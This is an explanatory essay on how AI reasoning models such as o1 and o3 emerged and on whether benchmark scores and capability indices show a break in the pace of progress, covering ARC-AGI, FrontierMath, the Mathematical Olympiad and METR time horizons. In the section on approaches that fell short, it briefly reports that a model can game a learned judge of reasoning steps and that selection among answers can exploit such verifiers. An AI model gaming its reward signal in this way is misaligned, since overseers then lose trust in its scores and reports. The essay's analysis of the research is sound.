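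OpenAI's next published step was a verifier that checked reasoning line by line, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). Human workers labelled 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and the researchers trained the verifier on these labels. The verifier then picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The researchers, who included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called improving the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step", but deliberately left it out of this study.

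In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, which examined how far inference compute could replace a bigger model. Earlier results were mixed, and many on mathematics were negative. Simply asking a model to revise its answers didn't work, so they trained one of Google's PaLM 2 models to revise and trained a separate verifier to judge individual steps. Matching the strategy to the difficulty of the question made inference compute more than four times as efficient as picking the best of many answers. On problems that the smaller model already solved some of the time, giving it extra inference compute could make it outperform a model 14 times larger with the same total compute. Extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest problems, where more pretraining worked better.

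The table compares these systems with o1.

| System | Chain of thought | Extra inference compute | How the answering model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | None | Tree search | Reinforcement learning from games against itself |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Short | 100 answers | Imitating human solutions |
| Wei and colleagues | Short | Slightly longer answers | No added training |
| Wang and colleagues | Short | 40 answers | No added training |
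| Zelikman and colleagues | Short | Slightly longer answers | Imitating its own correct reasoning |
| Lightman and colleagues | Step by step | Up to 1,860 answers | Imitating its own correct solutions, mainly for format |
| Snell and colleagues | Step by step | Revisions or search | Learning to revise wrong answers |
| o1 | Long | One long chain | Reinforcement learning |

All the main ingredients had been published by 2022, but none of the earlier language systems in the table combined a long chain of thought with full reinforcement learning on a strong base model.

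### What forecasters predicted

Several people named the combination in advance. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that the company's next language model, Gemini, would combine the strengths of AlphaGo with those of large language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* lists reinforcement learning and tree search among the techniques, and problem-solving and planning among the goals. But when Gemini launched that December, Hassabis said in an interview for Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* that the company was still thinking about planning and agents.

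Brown, who later worked on o1, made a more specific prediction when he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He said he would try to generalize the methods behind his game-playing programs, and that if he succeeded, language models might one day be 1,000 times better than GPT-4. He accepted that answers might become 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but argued that a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth it.

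The most quantitative forecast was Epoch AI's report of the same month. It estimated how much extra inference compute a developer would need to match a model with more training:

| Type of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
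| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Despite these ratios, the trade can be worthwhile because a single inference uses far less compute than training. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, one inference takes roughly the square root of the compute used in training, or about 10¹² operations for a model trained with 10²⁴. Using 100 times as much compute per inference is trivial for one hard question, but very expensive for a company that serves millions of users.

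A later check with real reasoning models supports the first row. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models whose training compute differs tenfold. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) and the others needed 111,300, a ratio of about 14. This is only a rough confirmation because the ratio measures tokens rather than compute, and a smaller model usually uses less compute per token.

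Epoch AI was wrong about who would get to use systems given more inference compute. It expected companies to keep inference cheap in their public products and to reserve these systems for internal use or a few customers. OpenAI put its first reasoning model in ChatGPT. Epoch AI's report studied chain of thought and repeated sampling as ways of using existing models, but it did not analyse reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, which made long answers worth the extra compute.

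By the end of 2023, there was also direct evidence that trained models could be improved cheaply. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some techniques applied after training improved models as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at less than 1% of the cost.

So informed people did predict the general method, but none of them predicted when it would work. The 16 months between OpenAI's "natural next step" and o1-preview could easily have been six months or four years. The size of the gain was partly predictable. Epoch AI noted that the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out almost three years apart, was roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, leaving aside improvements in algorithms. A careful reader could therefore have predicted that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute would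 bring a gain worth up to about three years of progress, but only on reasoning tasks. That reader would still have had to guess when anyone would use that much inference compute, and whether a new training method would make it a better substitute for training compute.

### Promising approaches that fell short

In 2023, the papers that led to o1 were harder to pick out than they are now that o1 exists, because other ideas looked at least as good.

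Step-by-step verification is the clearest case of earlier research suggesting the wrong prediction. Lightman and colleagues found that a verifier trained on individual steps clearly beat one trained only on final answers, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% on a fresh set of science and mathematics exam questions. A reasonable reader would have expected the next advance to come from judging steps, but R1 matched o1 after training that rewarded final answers.

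Later work suggests why judging solutions step by step disappointed. Snell and colleagues found that even simply selecting among many answers could exploit a verifier trained on OpenAI's 800,000 labels, probably because the verifier had learned from solutions written by a different model. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that such verifiers typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a model can game a learned judge of steps as well as one of answers.

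Tree search looked just as natural, given AlphaGo's success and Hassabis's plans for Gemini. DeepSeek tried both tree search and step-level rewards while developing R1, and reported that it had little success with either. Text has far more possible continuations at each point than a board game, and it is hard to train a model to judge which unfinished arguments are promising. A third popular idea, asking an ordinary model to criticise and correct itself, mostly failed on mathematics until developers trained models to do it.

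Step-level rewards may still have played some part in o1, whose training method remains secret. But a forecaster in 2023 who predicted "reinforcement learning plus more thinking" would have been right, though a prediction of a particular training method would quite likely have been wrong. The method that worked was simpler than many of the alternatives.

### Do weak precursors make progress gradual?

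People who think AI progress is gradual can cite this history as the pattern they expect, with weak versions first and better ones later. In 2021, readers of the published dialogue between Christiano and Yudkowsky were already disputing whether that inference holds, in an exchange about horses and cars.

One reader argued that a discontinuity doesn't require an unusual cause. If people discover a slow way of making progress first and a fast way later, the rate of progress will change abruptly when they switch, as it did when cars replaced horses. Christiano agreed that such switches happen all the time, but said they happen within continuous trajectories. The faster-improving method usually starts off worse and improves until it overtakes the old one, as cars did after many bad early models.

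The reader replied that the bad cars were part of the problem. Few people invested in them, which left more room for rapid improvement once money and talent moved over. Somebody with a horse business would have learned little from the existence of early cars, which did almost nothing to horses for years and then replaced them. The reader added that such upheavals can be rare and still account for much of technology's total effect, and that growth curves can't show the influence of something nobody has discovered yet.

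Christiano guessed that, for algorithms, about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale). Another participant, who had pressed him on sudden improvements in algorithms, eventually conceded that performance is much more continuous than ideas are, because turning an idea into results takes money and work.

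Much of this disagreement is about the difference between a jump in level and a change in slope. Suppose an old method scores 40 and gains 5 points a year, while a new one scores 10 and gains 15. Both reach 55 after three years. The best available score doesn't jump at that point, but it starts rising three times as fast. This is Christiano's story, and it already includes the break in the rate that the reader described. Now suppose the new method's developer keeps it private until year four. On its release, the best public score jumps from 60 to 70, which equals two years of progress at the old rate, even though the method improved steadily in the laboratory.

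Reasoning models fit parts of both accounts. Google and OpenAI both worked on the idea from 2021 or 2022, with some of their most senior researchers involved, so it was not neglected in the way the reader says investors neglected early cars. The delay seems to have come more from difficulty than from oversight, which supports Christiano's argument from competition. But the low estimated cost of R1's reinforcement learning suggests that developers had put little computation into the idea, and the reader expected rapid improvement under that condition.

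Before o1, earlier methods had improved results much more on easier problems than on harder ones. On GSM8K, writing out steps and voting among answers raised PaLM's score from 17.9% to 74.4% in 2022 with no new training. On MATH, step-by-step verification reached 78.2% in 2023, but it required hundreds of thousands of human labels and up to 1,860 attempts per problem. On the harder AIME exam, GPT-4o still did badly in 2024 even with voting, while o1 solved most problems in a single attempt. Reasoning had therefore been visibly improving on school mathematics for three years before o1, but someone who followed only the AIME would have seen very little progress until September 2024.

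## How far did scores in mathematics, coding, science and abstract puzzles depart from their earlier trends?

The AIME was one of several tests on which OpenAI reported large gains when it introduced o1. The table shows percentage scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and the full o1, based on one answer per problem.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Hard secondary-school mathematics with whole-number answers | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
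| MATH | Secondary-school competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces | Elo rating in simulated programming contests | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 865 points means the stronger player should win more than 99% of matches. On Codeforces, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 did better than 89%.

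The science gain varied by subject. OpenAI reports that o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics (92.8% against 59.5%) and 25 points in chemistry, but by only 8 points in biology. Physics questions probably involve more multi-step calculation, where a long chain of thought helps most.

These comparisons measure the gap between two kinds of model rather than a departure from a trend. Epoch AI plotted scores over time on a mock version of the AIME and found that non-reasoning models were improving slowly and that reasoning models scored well above that trend. On MATH, the size of the departure depends on which earlier system is used as the baseline. o1 beat GPT-4o by 34.5 points but beat OpenAI's 2023 step-by-step verification system by less than 17, although o1 needed only one attempt per problem.

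School mathematics soon stopped being a useful test. In July 2025, Noam Brown pointed out that laboratories had still been reporting scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, in 2024, and had since exhausted MATH and then the AIME as tests (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in graph theory, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

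### Where reasoning helped little

OpenAI asked people to choose between anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. People strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o already scored 88%, and the two o1 models scored only in the low 90s.

Epoch AI later compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on every test for which it had suitable pairs. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the tests, and gained more than five percentage points on most of the others. The clearest cases of no improvement were GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing, which tests creative fiction.

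Epoch AI suggests that developers can train models more easily on mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that weak image understanding may hold models back on GeoBench. Neither explanation fits every case, because reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also involves images, and on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. On AidanBench, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a later non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute.

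The 10% figure may make reasoning models look better than they are. Test designers tend to prefer questions with clear right answers, and this kind of training works best on such questions. A random sample of office work might include a larger share of tasks with little gain.

### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

FrontierMath is a set of 350 original, expert-written problems in advanced mathematics. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2% and that o3 could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*). In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the newly released o3 and got a score of about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

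The two figures come from different tests of different models. Epoch AI, quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), said the gap may exist because OpenAI used better supporting software, more inference compute, or an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch AI used a later set of 290. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 before its release, added that every released version used less compute than the one it tested.

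Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and that Epoch AI had not made this clear enough. Our World in Data notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Even a score of 10% on FrontierMath was at least five times the previous best. But that increase can't be converted into years of progress, because the benchmark was new and every earlier model had scored close to zero.

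SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source software. The newsletter Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* puts the best score at 4.4% at the start of 2024 and about 72% a year later, with the then unreleased o3. These scores don't show how much of this unusually large gain came from reasoning training, because developers also improved their base models that year, as well as the software that lets a model open files, edit them and run tests.

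### ARC-AGI-1: fifty years of progress, or one?

The most striking claims about o3 rest on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

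On ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, plain language models improved only from 0% (GPT-3) in 2020 to 5% (GPT-4o) in 2024. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

In years of earlier progress, the sum is:

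earlier rate = 5 points ÷ 4 years = 1.25 points a year

o3's lead over GPT-4o = 75.7 − 5 = 70.7 points

70.7 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 57 years

The high-compute score gives 66 years. Subtracting the months between GPT-4o and o3 barely changes either figure. On AI Impacts' scale, this would be a moderate discontinuity, well above the four or five years the group found in chess.

However, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists much higher scores on these puzzles from people who built software around a language model than from plain GPT models. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. Jeremy Berman's hybrid, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 53.6%. Both systems' scores are on the same 100 semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize used for o3.

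Scores rose steadily in a separate contest that required entrants to run their systems offline on modest hardware. The best score was 20% in 2020, 33% in 2023 and 55.5% in November 2024. Many entrants used test-time training, which briefly retrains the model on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

The choice of comparison changes the size of o3's jump enormously:

| Earlier trend | Points per year | o3's lead (at 75.7%) | Years of earlier progress |
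| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT models, 0% to 5%, 2020 to 2024 | 1.25 | 70.7 | 57 |
| Best plain language model, 0% to 14%, 2020 to 2024 | 3.5 | 61.7 | 18 |
| Best contest entry, 20% to 55.5%, 2020 to 2024 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 2.3 |
| Best contest entry, 33% to 55.5%, 2023 to 2024 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 0.9 |

The 14% in the second row is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score without extra software. The last two rows are rough because the contest used a different private set of 100 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues suspect the sets differ in difficulty. A score of 75.7% on only 100 puzzles also has a margin of error of about eight points either way from chance alone.

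The lead disappears if the comparison is with a large ensemble of cheap contest entries, which ARC Prize says could score 81% on the contest's private set. That figure probably overstates what one working system could do. The equivalent figure for 2020, 49%, was the share of puzzles that at least one team had solved. If ARC Prize calculated the 81% in the same way, it is a form of pass@k and assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer.

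ARC Prize argued that nobody could have got o3's results by spending more compute on GPT-4. But Chollet and colleagues had estimated that Greenblatt's GPT-4o search could reach 85% if it generated about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Nobody tested this estimate, but if it is roughly right, o3's advantage over that search was mainly efficiency.

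The preview version of o3 had also trained on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no access to a version that hadn't. This makes the comparison with GPT-4o less fair. It doesn't make the comparison with contest entries less fair, because their builders often trained them on hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles. The publicly released o3 did worse than the preview, scoring 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), about the same as Berman's hybrid four months earlier.

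The contest entries are the better comparison for testing the continuity view, because AI Impacts' question concerns measures that people were already trying to improve, and the 2024 contest offered $600,000 for reaching 85%. Compared with those entries, o3 was roughly one to two years ahead. But the contest systems could only solve these puzzles, whereas o3 was also very good at mathematics and programming. The 57-year figure still shows how abruptly general-purpose models acquired an ability that had previously required specialised software.

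### How a percentage scale distorts the result

All these calculations treat a percentage point as the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful. If a model's ability rises steadily, its score will usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly while nearly all the questions are too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. Steady progress through the middle will then look like a jump compared with the rate measured at the bottom.

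One common correction is to use log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds of a correct answer. Epoch AI fits a similar S-shaped curve when it relates training compute to test scores.

GPT-3's score of exactly 0% has no log-odds, so we have to assume a small success rate for it. GPT-3 failed all 400 public puzzles, which could easily happen to a model with a true success rate of 0.5%. Starting from 0.5%, the GPT models gained 2.35 log-odds units in four years, and o3 then gained another 4.08, equal to about seven years of progress at the earlier rate. Starting from 0.1%, o3's gain equals about four years. Both estimates are far below 57 years and somewhere near the size of the chess discontinuity, although the data are the same apart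 from an assumed success rate for GPT-3 that is too small for the test to detect.

Log-odds aren't the one correct scale either, and the choice of scale affects which score appears to have improved most. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose 65 points on the AIME and 34.5 on MATH. But the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of 3.5 on the AIME (from 90.7% to 25.6%) and by a factor of 7.6 on MATH (from 39.7% to 5.2%).

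Near a test's maximum score, the distortion works in the opposite direction. The best models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, only 11 points above o3's high-compute result from 2024, so someone who followed this test alone might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The released o3 scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles introduced in March 2025. These puzzles have the same format as those in ARC-AGI-1 but require more steps of reasoning. A typical one takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

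The table combines scores from several ARC Prize publications, including the running list in *Results*. A dash means there is no score to compare.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 53% | 3% at most | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
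| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% with OpenAI's setup |

ARC-AGI-2 went from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved in little more than a year, but with intermediate scores along the way. The best contest score then rose from 24% in November 2025 to 91.25% a year later, when four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.2% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open-weight model, and attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than a single decisive one.

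Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given only grids of numbers, referred to the numbers by their ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, but cannot say how much this raised its score. A developer can also generate new puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions, until few of the test puzzles are unfamiliar.

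ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, was designed to make such preparation harder. It consists of small turn-based games, and the player is not told the rules or the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game the first time they saw it, while the best AI model scored 0.5%.

The scoring itself can make steady progress look sudden. For each level, the score is:

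(actions a person needs ÷ actions the model needs)²

A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. If a model's action count halved every two months, starting at ten times the human count, its score would rise from 1% to 4%, 16% and then 64% over six months.

Wasted actions can't explain the launch scores, though. The test stops a model at about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level would score roughly 4% even at its slowest. The leading models scored below that, so they were failing to finish most levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found an almost binary pattern, in which once a leading model works out a game's rules, it plays about as efficiently as people do. This abruptness is more interesting than the kind the squared formula would produce, because it comes from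 how models solve the games.

Scores depended almost as much on the test setup as on the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model's only memory between turns is the notes it keeps. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in OpenAI's. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6's score by enabling the same two features. A near-zero score can therefore be misleading. In an earlier experiment, handcrafted software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

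The rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months reflects both better models and a better setup. On ARC Prize's standard setup, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra another step-function change, less than two years after using that phrase for o3. Two such changes so close together could equally reflect steep progress, because the tests are designed to be just out of reach of current models and scores on each new one start near zero.

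### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest mattered partly because Christiano and Yudkowsky had chosen it for a forecast. OpenAI's model worked under the human contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs and awarded them 35 out of 42 points.

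Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about new ability. It uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, while the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had nothing between the fairly manageable and the extreme.

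Earlier systems had already solved problems rated as harder. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from a similar American contest in May, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two others, but it needed repeated attempts and a procedure for choosing among them.

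The proofs contained few surprises, and four of the five mostly required following the obvious approach carefully. On the easiest problem, human solvers can see that one line must cover a side of a triangle, which reduces the problem to a small case. The AI models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Neither company's model found even the right answer to the sixth problem.

Epoch AI argues that the exam offered little opportunity to detect new abilities, so it doesn't prove that the models had none. Epoch AI does credit the models with a gain in reliability, since each produced five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission. That is a substantial gain. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of five problems would solve all five about 3% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so 59% of the time.

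Brown said that OpenAI had used new general techniques for tasks that are hard to check, and that the result surprised many researchers inside the company. Unlike an AIME answer, an Olympiad proof takes an expert hours to grade. If those techniques carry over to other subjects, they matter more than the medal, but the number of problems solved doesn't show whether they do.

### What people expected

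Published predictions erred in both directions. In June 2024, *Obsolete* predicted that the next generation of language models would disappoint, because it had seen only marginal improvement since GPT-4. By January 2025, it called that prediction wrong, mainly because of reasoning models, and suggested that progress might even be accelerating.

Chollet and colleagues also underestimated how soon scores would rise. Writing about the situation as of 5 December 2024, they called five months of failed attempts to win a $600,000 prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Fifteen days later OpenAI announced an o3 score above the prize threshold, though with far more compute than the contest allowed. Chollet and colleagues predicted the general direction better, expecting that within one to two years every leading AI system would use some form of search while answering.

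People who treated OpenAI's December announcement as a forecast of what they would soon be able to use would have expected 25% on FrontierMath and at least 76% on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath and, at its medium setting, 53% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize had suggested that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute. The smaller released version scored well below that, at no more than 3%.

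Some of the more successful predictions came from people who looked closely at what models could almost do. In March 2025, when every model did badly on the American olympiad, Epoch AI's analyst judged that o3-mini had much of what it needed to solve several of the problems, including the one rated 30. Deep Think solved that problem within two months. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that contest entrants needed mostly engineering work to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and four teams reached that score by December.

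ARC Prize's expectations for ARC-AGI-3 were less accurate. Before the launch, it thought even AI models that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. Six months later, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

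## Did the overall pace of AI progress change, and when?

A single test is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress, because models tend to go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a year or two. Researchers have two main ways to avoid this problem. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. METR, an organisation that studies how well AI models work on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Both measures show faster progress since 2024, but it is hard to tell which month the change began or how much of it came from reasoning models.

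### Putting models on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assume that the two determine the model's score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a test's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The number a, which differs between tests, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Software then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the real results, which in the original study were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

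The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Here is an invented example with a = 0.1:

| Model's capability | Easy test (difficulty 120) | Hard test (difficulty 140) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 27% | 5% |
| 130 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 73% |

If the weakest model had taken only the easy test and the strongest only the hard one, we could learn little about the gap between them from their scores of 27% and 73%. Because the middle model took both tests, we can use its scores to work out how much harder the hard test is, and so how far apart the other two models are.

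The ECI scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. "Constant pace" here means gaining the same number of points each year. A trend that is straight on the ECI could be curved on a different scale, so any claim that progress has accelerated depends partly on the choice of scale.

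A model's ECI also doesn't show how its ability varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than their overall capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Nor does a high ECI guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of its staff.

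### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's measure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is easier to interpret. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon might succeed 65% of the time on half-hour tasks and 35% of the time on two-hour tasks.

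The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

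Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts usually describe their pace by the doubling time. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original paper estimated a doubling time of seven months and identified a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. Time horizons would grow about 3.3-fold a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

### Eight curves and four measures

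The most careful attempt to check for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it assumes |
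| --- | --- |
| One straight line | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each improve at their own constant pace |
| Line with an optional bend | Constant pace that may change once |
| Log-augmented line | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of the time elapsed |
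| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The pace rises so fast that capability becomes infinite on some date |

A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and checked the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the check. It also tested whether removing a single model, or a block of dates, would change which curve did best.

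Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index). In this fit, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on each measure, several of the accelerating curves fit about as well. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence on whether it accelerated smoothly or broke suddenly from the earlier trend, which is the distinction that matters for the continuity debate.

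The two-line fit also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is imprecise. Within a few months, developers began using more inference compute, doing more reinforcement learning and having their models write out long reasoning, and the study can't separate these changes.

The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they overlap. The FrontierMath problems count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. When Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict METR's time horizons, the scores accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale).

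WeirdML V2 was the exception. It showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on setups like this one, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Another possible reason is that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

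If the first explanation is right, the acceleration may be narrower than the headline result suggests. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately targeted and where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. More tests in other subjects would help show whether it did, but few cover a wide enough range of models to reveal a long-term trend.

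### How many years ahead were o1-mini and o1?

The ECI allows the kind of calculation that AI Impacts uses to size a discontinuity, with fewer of the distortions that affect percentage scores. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 put the record at 130.0 in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later, a little above o1-preview's 135.8. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, so:

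score predicted by the trend = 130.0 + 6 × 0.23 years ≈ 131.4

o1-mini's excess = 136.6 − 131.4 = 5.2 points

5.2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.9 years of earlier progress

The 90% interval for o1-mini's score is 133.0 to 138.0, which gives a range of 0.3 to 1.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for the full o1, which scored 142.7 in December. It also shows the results with a baseline of 8 points a year, taken from Epoch AI's earlier analysis of data back to December 2021.

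| Model | Years ahead at 6 points a year | Years ahead at 8 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.1) | 0.6 (0.1 to 0.8) |
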